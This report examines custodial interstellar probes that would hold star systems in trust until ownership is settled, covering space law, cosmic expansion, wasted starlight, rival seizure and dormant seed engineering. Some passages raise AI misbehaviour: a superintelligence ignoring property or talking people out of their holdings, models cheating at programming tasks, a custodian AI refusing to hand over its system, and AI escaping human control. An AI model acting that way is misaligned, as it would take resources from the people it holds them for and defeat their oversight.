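# How much custodial space probes should build and defend before ownership is settled

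## Sending probes before deciding who owns what

A custodial probe would be an uncrewed spacecraft that travels to another star and holds what it finds there in trust while people on Earth decide who should own it. Nobody could build one today. The idea comes from a small literature on what humanity might do with the resources of other star systems and how badly a hasty division of them could go. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues in *Space governance* that almost all of humanity's long-run future could lie beyond Earth, so early rules might prevent an irreversible mistake. It also finds it much less clear how to make a difference here than in some of the areas it recommends most highly.

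The custodian is whoever or whatever holds a star system for owners not yet chosen. The term includes the AI that steers the probe. A claimant is a person, state or group that may eventually receive a share.

### How the stars might come within reach

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, is about 4.2 light-years away. Voyager 1, which is leaving the solar system at about 17 kilometres a second, would need about 75,000 years to cover that distance. A craft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need 42 years. Known physics permits such speeds, but reaching them and braking at the far end would take a great deal of energy. The energy needed grows with mass, so most designs leave out people and everything that keeps them alive.

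A small craft has to make on arrival whatever it cannot bring. A self-replicating probe would land on an asteroid or moon, mine it, and build a factory to make more probes, which could fly on to other stars. Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar flight, describes REPRO, an early design by the researcher Robert Freitas for a fusion-powered probe that would build one copy of itself from local material every 500 years. Freitas later considered probes no larger than sewing needles, each carrying one or more AIs.

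The copying matters because it compounds. If every probe makes one copy every 500 years, their number doubles each time, and 37 doublings turn one probe into about 137 billion, enough for every star in the galaxy on a low estimate. That takes 18,500 years (the author's own calculation, which ignores travel). Crossing the galaxy takes much longer, about a million years for 100,000 light-years at a tenth of light speed. Distance therefore limits expansion more than copying does, and whoever launches first needs only one working probe.

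Most people who take this seriously expect AI to do the engineering. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario intended as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. A supplement discusses what happens to space afterwards.

### Why decide later

An early division of space could make chance advantages permanent. *How to make the future better* argues that a country or company that grabs unowned resources in the solar system could turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent material superiority. Other stars raise the same problem on a larger scale. If shares depend on how much wealth people happen to hold when advanced AI arrives, the result could be lock-in, a state of affairs that later generations can no longer change.

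Expectations about ownership also do damage well before any probe leaves. The supplement points out that if people expect bargaining power to decide the split, they will spend the years of fastest AI progress competing for power when they should be cooperating to reduce AI's dangers. Postponing the decision helps with this only if people believe it won't reward what they grab now. A promise to decide in two hundred years, without specifying who decides, mostly encourages ambitious people to seek control over whoever will make the decision.

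People also don't yet know exactly what probes should prevent. The supplement proposes forbidding torture and slavery everywhere, but concedes that drawing the exact boundaries might take serious reflection even with superintelligent help, because that requires first working out which experiences are bad for the one having them. Physical dangers are no better understood. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by the research group Forethought, suggests that it may be better to expand once technology is nearly mature, when people know what they have to guard against.

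Temporary arrangements can also be easier to agree on than final ones. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* gives the example of Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements, which helped to bring other countries in. Negotiations for definitive agreements opened five years later, and those agreements took effect four years after that. The precedent is modest, because nine years is a short wait and the members could all meet in person, but it is some evidence that countries will join an institution before its final terms are settled.

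Forethought raises the cautious option of delaying launches until people have settled the rules that the probes will carry. Waiting would waste some resources, and it works only if everyone who could launch a probe agrees not to. Forethought warns that in a free-for-all, settlers might race to claim as much as possible and burn up resources on ever faster probes, though it considers the size of that waste quite unclear. Under custody, probes go out early to hold the space, and people decide who owns it later.

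Because radio signals travel faster than probes, people on Earth can launch probes first and still have some time to decide who owns what. If a star is 1,000 light-years away, a probe at half the speed of light arrives after 2,000 years and a signal after 1,000, so a decision made up to 1,000 years after launch can reach the star by the time the probe does. At 99% of light speed, the trip takes about 1,010 years and the time to decide shrinks to about ten (again the author's own arithmetic). A fast custodial probe will therefore probably arrive before the ownership decision does, and it will need standing orders to follow until then.

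### The law as it stands

The main agreement is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article I lets all states explore and use space and gives them free access to every area of a celestial body. Article II rules out "national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, by means of use or occupation", or in any other way. The treaty therefore bars states from annexing a star, but it has no procedure for awarding one to anyone else.

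How far the ban reaches is disputed. In *How do we settle the final frontier?*, the economist Alexander William Salter (2026) argues that a purely private settlement is easier to reconcile with Article II than a government one, because a privately owned community does not extend any state's sovereignty. Article VI requires a state to authorise and supervise private activity, but he does not consider this supervision to be jurisdiction. If he is right, the treaty offers weak protection against a private party that arrives first and stays.

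States also disagree about whether extracting a resource counts as appropriating it. The United States legalised commercial extraction in 2015, and an article in The Space Review lists Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan among the countries that have also legislated on space mining. The European Society of International Law's *Space Mining in Practice* calls the legality of space mining "highly controversial among states and experts alike". A United Nations working group has been drafting non-binding principles. One clause under discussion in October 2025 would have declared that extraction does not inherently amount to national appropriation. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) lists it among the proposals on which members had reached no common understanding. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus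 at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) reports that the chair published a consolidated draft in September 2026 that selects, merges or drops earlier alternatives. States can still revise the draft, and talks continue ahead of a session in April 2027.

The White House's *The American Declaration of Freedom in Space* (2026), which President Trump signed on 3 November, changes none of this. It proclaims all space beyond Earth "the province of all humans" and declares that Americans may explore it, use it and stay there permanently if they follow American law and the country's international obligations. Cowing, who reprinted the text in *Presidential Outer Space Proclamation* (2026), asked what it does that treaties had not done decades ago. Smith (2026), in *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"*, found no direction or funding in it, only very long-term aspirations. Scott Pace, who was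 executive secretary of the National Space Council in Trump's first term, told Smith that the "province" phrase fits the 1967 treaty and does not make space a global commons in the legal sense. The declaration is more interesting politically, because it puts the president of the leading space power on record in favour of settlement "to the farthest depths of space", with nothing about how anyone would share it out.

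### Two ways to postpone

The AI 2040 supplement suggests releasing space resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on. If each later date is ten times the one before (this report's extrapolation), the final 10% would be released in ten billion years, after the Sun has become a white dwarf. Even if the later releases came sooner, 70% of the resources would still have no owner a thousand years from now.

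A critic of the plan proposes allocating space by distance. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now, and some future competition or civic process would assign each further shell of 1,000 light-years in turn. Much less would be allocated at the start. If the Milky Way is treated as an even disc 100,000 light-years across, a circle with a radius of 1,000 light-years covers (1,000 ÷ 50,000)² of it, or one part in 2,500 (the author's own calculation). A first allocation of a tenth of the galaxy would be 250 times as large. The shells also follow the order in which anyone could reach them. Nobody can use a star 5,000 light-years away for at least 5,000 years, so assigning it today wouldn't let anyone use it sooner.

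The critic objects mainly to the scenario's epilogue, in which people may sell their claims and early wealth turns into permanent holdings of galaxies. Resources provide computation, and computation could extend life, so in the critic's view the poor of that world are condemned to die sooner because of how wealth was distributed in one particular decade. Russia's voucher privatisation serves as a warning. Citizens received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people held control. The critic would either ban the sale of shares altogether or keep most resources back for later rounds, in which people can repair whatever went wrong in the earlier ones.

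Later rounds create new problems. Someone could make thousands of copies of themselves, or raise loyal offspring, and collect a share for each. Counting all copies as one claimant would address the copying but do little about the offspring. The winners of early rounds can also use what they hold to improve their own abilities and win again, or to change the next round's rules in their favor. A long postponement therefore requires somebody to protect the allocation process as well as the stars, and protecting the process seems harder.

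### If property rights do not survive

All of this assumes that an ownership decision would be binding, and some sceptics think it would not be. They argue that property depends on someone's power to enforce it, and that after superintelligence the strongest power will be the AI, which could ignore a share register. The Aztecs' gold did not protect them from better-armed Spaniards. An AI that honoured contracts to the letter could still talk people into signing their holdings away, and a group of AIs might respect one another's property but not that of humans. Even a benevolent AI would have little reason to preserve the existing distribution of wealth, so early buyers could not rely on it to protect their holdings.

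People who expect a more orderly transition reply that companies are trying to train AI to follow a written specification, within the law and under human authority. If that works, officials would ask their AIs how to get through the transition safely, and existing institutions would develop into the new ones, partly because nobody had time to replace them. Sceptics answer that models already cheat at programming tasks and that rules written for chatbots will not constrain a superintelligence.

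Neither side has established much beyond plausibility, but people can decide on custody without settling the dispute. If AI escapes human control completely, no scheme of custody helps, and a probe carrying factories or weapons only adds to the loss. If AI stays under control and the old titles lapse anyway, custody does better than early sale, because a galaxy held in trust is still available to whatever process comes next, while a buyer's certificate is worthless. In both cases the sceptics' point about power also applies to the custodian, since whoever can keep others out of a star system owns it in every sense but the legal one. The claimants' security therefore has to come mainly from how people build and limit the custodian, because a document on Earth can provide very little of it.

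### Three levels of custody

No published work appears to compare the options for a custodian. They fall into three levels, each adding equipment to the one before.

| Level | What the probe carries | What it may do | What it must not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant seed | Repair tools, sensors, a transmitter and a small factory under lock | Keep itself in repair, watch, report and wait for orders | Build anything more, copy itself or obstruct other arrivals |
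| Builder | The same, with the factory unlocked and able to copy itself | Mine, build energy collectors and hold their output in escrow | Spend the output on its own projects, release it early, build weapons or launch probes without authority |
| Armed custodian | The builder's equipment, plus long-range sensors and weapons | Repel rival expansion into the system it holds | Attack beyond that system, favour one claimant or refuse to hand over |

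Energy collectors are mirrors or panels that surround a star and capture much of its light, together called a Dyson swarm. In escrow, a neutral party holds an asset until a stated condition is met, in this case the settlement of ownership. Rival expansion means somebody settles a held system outside the agreed process. The armed level resembles Forethought's nightwatchman, an AI guard aboard every probe, but the nightwatchman would mainly police the settlers it travels with.

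The 1967 treaty poses a greater legal problem at each level. A seed that sits on an asteroid and takes only what it needs for repairs is hard to describe as appropriating anything. A builder that dismantles asteroids for material raises the disputed question of whether the treaty allows extraction. An armed custodian turns ships away from places where Article I guarantees free access, so without a new agreement it would be an occupier.

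An agreement to postpone ownership sets when title passes, but not which of these options the probes should follow until then. Under the staged release, 90% of resources start without an owner, and that 90% could be untouched, under construction or under guard. The right choice depends on facts that the case for postponement doesn't cover. If nobody outside the process can launch a probe, weapons add risk without protecting against anything. If a lone settler could seize an undefended system and hold it for good, a dormant seed could do little more than observe the seizure. Building has the further problem that it makes some of the claimants' decisions for them. If a custodian has already turned the planets into mirrors, a claimant who wanted them left whole can no longer have that.

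## What is lost while ownership waits

Claimants can lose resources in three ways while ownership is unsettled. Cosmic expansion carries distant galaxies out of reach, stars give off light that nobody collects, and someone outside the agreed process could settle a system first. The first two losses are a tiny fraction of the total each year, but a rival could take a whole system at once.

### Galaxies that slip out of reach

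Gravity binds the Milky Way to 54 other galaxies in the Local Group. Galaxies beyond the group are receding because the space in between is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Light that leaves Earth today will therefore reach only galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light-years. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calls this region the affectable universe, because nothing people do from now on can affect anything outside it.

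The sphere shrinks because a flash of light sent next year will be too late to reach the galaxies now at its very edge. Its radius falls by about one light-year a year, measured in today's distances. Volume varies with the cube of the radius, so a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light-years loses about three parts in 16.5 billion each year, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord puts the loss at about one part in 5 billion. The sphere contains roughly 20 billion galaxies, and about three of them leave it every year.

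A delay of a million years would put about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, a delay of 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. After about 150 billion years, only the Local Group would remain within reach. Ord says this is "not really" cause to rush. A year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the speed of the probes, their chance of success or the quality of what they eventually build by one part in 5 billion.

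The proportions lost to waiting are nearly the same for any probe faster than about 2% of light speed, but slower probes can reach far less volume to begin with. A probe travelling at half the speed of light can reach half as far as light can, and so an eighth of the volume. Making probes 1% faster would add about 3% to the volume they can reach, enough to make up for roughly 150 million years of waiting (the author's own calculation).

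These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. The measurements Ord relied on agreed with that to within about 10%. If dark energy thinned out quickly enough as space grew, the limit would disappear. If it grew denser, there would be much less time for everything, because the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

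Cosmic expansion will not put any star in the Milky Way out of reach, including those that probes would visit first. Sending a probe to a system 1,000 light-years away therefore saves nothing that expansion would otherwise take. Only probes sent to other galaxies can prevent such losses, and even at light speed, reaching half of the galaxies in the reachable sphere would take about 30 billion years.

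### Orders that a distant probe cannot receive

A probe could secure a receding galaxy and then be out of contact with the people it holds the galaxy for. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, counts the probe's trip and each later message against a single limit. Because the universe is expanding, light leaving today can cover only about 16.6 billion light-years. A probe travelling at half light speed to a galaxy at distance R uses up 2R of that distance, its report home uses another R, and Earth's reply another R. The reply arrives only if 4R is no more than 16.6 billion light-years, so the galaxy has to be within about 4.15 billion light-years, half as far as the probe could travel.

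Faster probes reach more galaxies but can communicate with Earth from a smaller share of them. The table applies Olson's formula to four speeds. Some of the percentages are his, and the author calculated the rest.

| Probe's speed | Share of the reached volume that can report to Earth | Share that can report and get a reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 75% | 58% |
| 26% | 50% | 28% |
| 50% | 30% | 12.5% |
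| Close to light speed | 12.5% | 4% |

An order that Earth sends without waiting for a report does much better. A signal that leaves a million years after the probe can still reach every galaxy except those in the outermost million light-years of the sphere, and no probe slower than 99.99% of light speed could reach those anyway (again the author's own arithmetic). If people settle ownership within a million years, a signal can therefore reach practically every probe, provided that the probe can detect something so faint. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a scenario in which spacecraft build an array of radio telescopes on arrival to receive further instructions. A dormant seed could not do this under its standing orders.

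So the claimants could probably tell a distant custodian who owns its galaxy. But over most of the volume, the custodian could never ask what an ambiguous clause meant, and nobody on Earth could ever find out whether it had obeyed. Olson compares settling such regions, as seen from home, to settling the inside of a black hole. One of the space governance questions 80,000 Hours lists is which rules should apply to instructions sent to automated craft after they have left. For most receding galaxies, those rules would have to work without feedback.

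Nearer galaxies can exchange more messages before the expansion of the universe cuts them off. NGC 300, about 6 million light-years away and the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, could exchange some 2,770 successive one-way messages with the Milky Way. Expansion sets no such limit within the Local Group, though messages there still take time to arrive.

### Starlight that nobody collects

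A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years. If its output were steady, each year of waiting would waste one part in 10 billion of its lifetime light, and a thousand years would waste one part in 10 million (the author's own calculation). The Sun is nearly halfway through its life, so these fractions almost double as shares of its remaining light. The smallest red dwarfs burn for trillions of years and lose less than one part in a trillion each year. A giant star that lasts 10 million years would lose one part in 10,000 over a thousand years, so anyone hurrying to save starlight would start with the giants.

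In absolute terms, the waste is enormous. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, while Ord estimates that humanity controls about 12 trillion watts. The Sun therefore gives off about as much energy in one second as humanity would use in a million years at that rate (author's calculation).

Starlight may also be a small part of a star's value. Less than 0.1% of the mass of stars ever leaves them as light. Matter falling into a black hole releases about 5.7% of its mass as light, at least 57 times as much. Ord thinks that if future engineers could exploit this or a similar process, the starlight lost before collectors arrived would be insignificant. His argument depends on technology that nobody has, whereas collecting sunlight needs only a great many panels or mirrors.

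It also matters whether the claimants want the energy soon. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling, so the same store of energy could in principle support far more computation in the distant future. Ord notes that other researchers have disputed the value of waiting, and that hardware may never work at such low temperatures. Even so, postponing the use of energy need not be a loss, whereas nobody can recover the energy a star has already radiated into empty space.

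### Which ethical views count the delay as a loss

*Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the best-known estimate of what delay loses. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies around ours, contains 10¹³ stars, that machinery around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second. Each star could then run 10²⁵ minds at once, and all of them together 10³⁸. If each life lasts about a century, a century's delay forgoes about 10³⁸ lives, or 10²⁹ a second. If simulated people don't count, and an average star supports 10 billion biological humans instead, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

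Bostrom concludes that avoiding catastrophe matters more than speed, even though those numbers seem to call for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small fraction of the total, while a catastrophe could lose all of it. He estimates that reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of potential) by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By Ord's later figures, delay loses even less, since the affectable universe takes about 50 million years to shrink by 1%. Bostrom used the phrase *astronomical waste* for what is lost through delay, but the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term gives examples of writers who use it for failed or flawed expansion.

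The argument applies most directly to total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible no matter whose it is or when it occurs. It also applies to people who value friendship, knowledge or beauty, if they think that more of these is better and that later counts as much as sooner. Both groups have reason to regret every wasted second, but they should accept a thousand-year wait for even a very slight improvement in the outcome.

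On a person-affecting view, by contrast, people have obligations mainly to those who exist or will come to exist, and nobody is wronged by never having been born. Unused starlight then matters only if it would have benefited someone who is alive or will be born. If nobody alive today will survive to enjoy the stars, they lose nothing by delay. If some might survive because medicine learns to halt ageing, Bostrom thinks speed becomes a serious consideration, since people die while they wait. Even a delay of a thousand years, which is trivial for a star, is far longer than a human life. How strong a reason this is to rush to other stars depends on whether living people could use more than the Sun provides. Bostrom points out that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than people of much more modest means, but also that people with longer lives and larger minds might keep benefiting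 from more resources.

A claimant who only wants income from distant property has little reason to regret losing receding galaxies, because goods, energy and even news could never come back from most of them. Olson makes this point about a superintelligence with purely local aims, to which up to seven-eighths of the volume it could settle would be worthless. He compares caring about that volume anyway to caring about descendants one will never meet. Many people do care about such descendants, so galaxies beyond contact may still matter as places where someone could live well, though not as assets.

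### Systems that somebody else takes

Claimants lose nothing to a rival until it settles a system, and then they may lose the whole system, so this loss has no yearly rate. Forethought explains how it could become permanent. If star systems are much easier to defend than to capture, which is uncertain, whoever holds them first can keep them indefinitely. A rule that whoever reaches a system first owns it would then cause the lock-in that postponing ownership decisions is meant to prevent. Owners could still sell or give systems away, but the final distribution would depend heavily on the initial one.

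On Earth, seizures have tended not to last. Conquerors die, their heirs want different things, and a new weapon or a change in trade upsets the old order. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove each of these causes. A ruler's AI could keep copies of itself in several places and check its successors against the original, so its goals need not drift. People might stop ageing, or design successors who share their values. Once society had discovered nearly everything it could, few inventions would be left that could overturn a ruler. The combination is speculative, and some of it may prove impossible. But a seizure needs only one of these developments to outlast any human government so far.

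The launches could also happen fast. Forethought estimates that sending small craft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to all the reachable galaxies beyond it, would take minutes or hours of the Sun's total output. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that one short burst of self-replicating probe launches might settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle, and that this could be hard to reverse.

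An early start would not protect the claimants if a rival had faster craft. Suppose a custodial probe leaves at half the speed of light and a rival leaves 50 years later at nine-tenths. The rival gains about 0.89 years per light-year, so it overtakes the probe after about 56 light-years and reaches everything farther away first (author's calculation). Launching slow probes early may therefore secure little beyond nearby space.

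Rivals could also come from other civilisations, which no agreement on Earth would bind. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, finds that almost any plausible detection of another expanding civilisation would mean some limit on how far ours could spread. This matters more for remote galaxies than for nearby stars, because another civilisation is more likely to reach part of a larger region.

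Whether a seizure is a loss to the world, and not only to the claimants, depends on what the rival does. A total utilitarian would value a star system full of happy settlers just as much if they had broken the rules to take it. Someone who cares about fair shares, or about people having a say in how the future goes, would call the seizure theft even if the settlers were happy. Both have reason to fear a rival who fills a system with suffering and can never be removed.

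### Whether there would be any rivals

Jordan Stone, who works on space governance, doubts that races to other stars matter much. Stone describes three stages of competition for the long-term future. First, somebody might win control of Earth with the most powerful AI or with machines that copy themselves. If nobody does, the contest moves to the Sun's energy, and then to the galaxy if nobody wins that either. Stone's rough guess is that the contest on Earth settles about 70% of the long-term future, the contest for the Sun about 30%, and the race to other stars a negligible share.

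The case for starting with the Sun is that growth compounds. Collectors power the industry that makes more collectors, so a lead of a few years can become overwhelming. Stone imagines one group heading straight for Alpha Centauri while another stays to build around the Sun. The group that stays can soon launch more and faster probes, and it can block the lasers that the travellers need to accelerate or brake. On this account, anyone who wants the galaxy should take the solar system first, and whoever takes it can stop everyone else from leaving.

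Stone allows that this may be a minority opinion and reads William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, two researchers associated with Forethought, as treating interstellar races as important. The percentages are guesses, as Stone acknowledges, but the underlying point is good. If one power has already won, an armed custodian has no rivals to guard against.

That argument has less force in the cases where custody is a practical question. An outright winner doesn't need to hold anything in trust for others, though it might choose to. People are more likely to bargain over custody when nobody has won, and then several powers may be able to launch probes. A single winner could also divide later, or lose control of its own settlers. Even a small chance of seizure can matter. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a rival takes a system during a thousand-year wait is 10,000 times the share of a Sun-like star's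 lifetime light that goes to waste in the same period (the author's own comparison).

### Matching custody to the losses

Each level of custody addresses a different loss.

| Loss | After one year | After a thousand years | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies receding out of reach | 1 part in 5 billion | 1 part in 5 million | Arrival, which a dormant seed achieves |
| Starlight from a Sun-like star | 1 part in 10 billion | 1 part in 10 million | Energy collectors, which need a builder |
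| Seizure by a rival | Nothing, or the whole system | Nothing, or the whole system | Defence, which needs an armed custodian |

A dormant seed keeps a receding galaxy available only if it carries everything needed to develop it later, because Earth will eventually be unable to send missing parts. Inside the Milky Way, a seed prevents neither of the gradual losses, but it is useful because it will already be there when a decision arrives and can observe who else comes.

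Over a thousand years, collectors around a Sun-like star could save at most one ten-millionth of its lifetime output. If permission to build them adds more than one chance in ten million that the custodian never hands the system over, the claimants can expect to lose more than they gain (the author's own calculation, assuming that they value energy in proportion to its amount). For a wait of only a century, the limit is one in a hundred million. Nobody today can guarantee an AI's behavior to anything like that standard. Because weapons might save a whole system, they could justify a much larger risk, but only if a rival is likely enough to come and the weapons would stop it.

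## Dormant seed probes

A dormant seed only has to keep itself in repair and wait for orders, but nobody seems to have designed one in detail. The closest thing is Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate, in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), of what it would take to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy within reach. They wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens, by showing how easily aliens could have come here. Their probes would start building as soon as they landed, whereas a dormant seed would make the same kind of journey and then wait.

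### Six hours of sunlight

The estimate assumes that people will eventually be able to do on purpose whatever happens in nature, and that they can automate any task they can do. An acorn weighing as little as a gram can build an oak, which is in effect a factory for more acorns. By analogy, Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the replicator, the part of the probe that lands, has a mass of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, the mass of the replicator in Freitas's design.

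Most of the launch mass is there to stop the probe. A fixed launcher at home supplies the speed, but the probe has to carry its own brakes. For a rocket, the rule is:

launch mass ÷ landed mass = exp[artanh(v/c) ÷ (u/c)]

Here v is the cruising speed, c is the speed of light and u is the effective exhaust speed, which they put at about 4% of light speed for nuclear fission, 8% for fusion and 57% for antimatter. The ratio climbs steeply with v. A fusion rocket needs about 670 kilograms at launch for every kilogram it lands if it brakes from half the speed of light, and about 450,000 if it brakes from 80%.

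| How the probe brakes | Speed | Launch mass | Copies per galaxy | Galaxies in range | Sun's output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 2 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 2 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 40 | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| No main rocket (cosmic expansion slows it) | 99% | 1 kg | 40 | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

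The six hours in the title therefore refer to the fusion case, which covers less than a fifth of the galaxies that the fastest probes could reach. All four times assume that collectors around the Sun, built by dismantling Mercury, turn a third of its light into usable power, and that the launcher wastes half of that power. The six-hour figure also depends heavily on how small a working replicator can be. The evidence for a 30-gram replicator comes mostly from acorns, and with a 500-tonne replicator the fusion launch would take 11,400 years of the Sun's output.

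The number of copies needed depends on dust. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine an unshielded probe that folds up to a frontal area of one square centimetre and can survive an impact with the energy of a grenade blast. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with that much energy. If a probe's path contains x such grains on average, its chance of missing them all is exp(−x), so about one probe in exp(x) gets through. For the farthest galaxies, exp(x) is about 31, which they round up to 40 copies to "guarantee that one arrives".

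If each of forty copies has a 1-in-31 chance of arriving, there is about a 73% chance that at least one does, and raising that to 99% would take about 140 copies (author's calculation). Extra copies take few resources, so this matters little. A mistake about dust would matter a great deal, because ten times as many dangerous grains would raise the number of copies needed for an average of one arrival per galaxy from 31 to 31^10, or several hundred trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg say their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency are the most vulnerable.

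Later work makes the probes heavier but does not change the conclusion. In the follow-up *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) calls the 2013 model an existence proof and adds limits that it left out. At 87% of light speed, for example, interstellar hydrogen strikes the front of a probe with about 46 kilowatts per square metre, more than thirty times the strength of sunlight at Earth. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), whose author warns that they are not a physicist, allows 10 to 50 tonnes of shielding and other equipment per tonne of payload, and 100 to 1,000 probes per galaxy. The author calculates that launching a trillion 50-tonne probes at 90% of light speed, with the same losses as before, would take about three years of the Sun's output, which is still very short on a cosmic timescale.

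*Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) points out that nobody can accelerate dust grains to the speeds of these collisions in a laboratory, and that no theory describes what the grains would do to a shield.

### One seed, from launch to landing

A custodial probe within the Milky Way has good reason to travel more slowly, because dust is much denser between the stars than between galaxies. Take a one-tonne seed bound for a star 1,000 light-years away at a tenth of light speed. It arrives after 10,000 years. (The figures for this seed are the author's own, worked out from the sources' formulas.)

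A coilgun, a long line of magnetic coils, could launch the seed. To reach 10% of light speed at 100 times Earth's gravity, the gun would have to be about 460 million kilometres long (v² ÷ 2a), three times the distance from Earth to the Sun. Reaching 90% of light speed at the same acceleration would take a gun about 800 times the Earth–Sun distance. A laser pushing on a sail could accelerate the seed more gently, but other traffic would have to stay out of the beam.

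During the cruise, the seed needs a thick front shield. Hippke, Leyland and Learned (2017), in *Interstellar communication. VII. Benchmarking inscribed matter probes*, suggest one centimetre plus a millimetre for every parsec (3.26 light-years) at this speed. Over 1,000 light-years that comes to 32 centimetres, or about 700 kilograms of graphite per square metre. *Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes* (2017) estimates that dust would wear away 5 kilograms per square metre over 1.8 parsecs, or about 850 kilograms over 1,000 light-years. The two figures roughly agree, although both extrapolate a long way from short trips. A 30-gram probe could not carry such a shield. According to *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (2016), a single grain wider than 15 micrometres would destroy a gram-scale craft, so very light probes would have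 to rely on being narrow and numerous.

Braking from a tenth of light speed is far easier than braking from 80%. A fusion rocket needs 3.3 tonnes at the start for each tonne it lands, and a fission rocket needs 12.5. A magnetic sail, a superconducting coil whose field pushes against charged gas, would save most of that fuel, but it works poorly at low speeds, so a rocket would still have to finish the braking. With fusion braking and a square metre of shield that it drops beforehand, the seed weighs about four tonnes at launch. Its kinetic energy is then about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ joules. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, puts humanity's power use at about 20 trillion watts, while Ord puts it at 12 trillion. At the higher figure, humanity uses as much energy as the seed carries in about 25 hours.

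*Preliminary Notes* favours landing on a metal-rich asteroid close to the star, where neither an atmosphere nor strong gravity would hinder the probe. Ellery considers our Moon the ideal manufacturing base for a visiting probe. Either would suit a long wait, since airless, inactive bodies have no weather. Lacki (2026) notes in *Dust to Dust* that artefacts on such bodies could last for millions of years, damaged only by radiation and the occasional meteoroid.

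### What dormancy requires

Far from any star, the seed has to carry its own power source. *Preliminary Notes* suggests the slow decay of uranium, plus a small reactor that runs only for repairs and manoeuvres. But a kilogram of uranium-238 releases only about a hundred-thousandth of a watt, so producing one watt would take about 100 tonnes (the author's own estimate). A one-tonne seed would have to rely on the reactor, or on an isotope that decays faster but still lasts 10,000 years. After landing, it can use starlight.

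Stored data should survive well. Hippke and colleagues calculate that cosmic rays displace fewer than 10¹¹ atoms a year in a cubic centimetre that contains about 10²³, which over a million years is less than about one atom in a million. Ten centimetres of polyethylene stops only about 30% of these rays, so the researchers would use the mass for error correction instead of shielding. If one bit in a million is wrong in each of three copies, a majority vote among them fails for about three bits in a trillion (again the author's own calculation). The copies must be stored well apart, because a single ray damages neighbouring atoms together.

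The machinery that reads the data is much more likely to fail. The two Voyager spacecraft have worked for almost half a century, but NASA reports that each loses about 4 watts a year as its plutonium decays. Engineers have been turning off instruments to save power, and NASA (2025) hoped to keep at least one running on each craft into the 2030s. The Voyagers have also had help from engineers when faults occurred. Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data in November 2023, and collectSPACE reported that engineers couldn't check its health again for five months. A seed 1,000 light-years away would have to wait 2,000 years after reporting a fault to receive instructions for dealing with it.

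*Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) suggests, based on Voyager 2's first 42 years, that advanced probes could last 10 to 100 times as long. Even the upper figure, 4,200 years, is less than half of this seed's journey. According to *Research Programs Arising from 'Oumuamua Considered as an Alien Craft* (2021), the longest design life of any current technology is 10,000 years, for a mechanical clock called the Clock of the Long Now. The paper also states that a machine nobody can repair has a 99% chance of surviving its mission if its mean time to failure is five times the mission's length. At a constant failure rate, the chance is exp(−1/5), or about 82%. A 99% chance requires a mean time to failure of about 100 times the mission's length, which for this seed is a million years.

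Sending several seeds is an easier way to achieve high reliability. If the mean time to failure is only 10,000 years, each seed has a 37% chance of arriving in working order, and ten give a 99% chance that at least one does. The 99% figure depends on the seeds failing independently, but ten seeds of one design could all have the same flaw.

A probe that waits much longer than its journey took will need repairs. *Preliminary Notes* proposes that it carry raw material and make its own spare parts, using the manufacturing equipment it needs on arrival anyway. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) says that we do not know the limits of technology's ability to maintain itself. A self-repairing probe also can't be fully dormant, because its factory has to run now and then to replace worn parts. The lock on the factory can therefore only be a rule about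 what it makes and how much. How quickly a seed could become powerful depends partly on how well that rule holds.

The last requirement is a receiver, which can be small. A one-gigawatt infrared laser behind a ten-metre mirror near Earth would deliver about 1,000 photons a second to a one-metre telescope 1,000 light-years away, according to the author's own calculation using Hippke and colleagues' formula. The seed could save power by listening for one day a year if Earth repeated each order for more than a year. When an order arrives, the seed has to confirm that the order is genuine, test its equipment and replace whatever has failed before unlocking the factory. It should probably test the receiver most often, because it will never start building if it can't receive the order.

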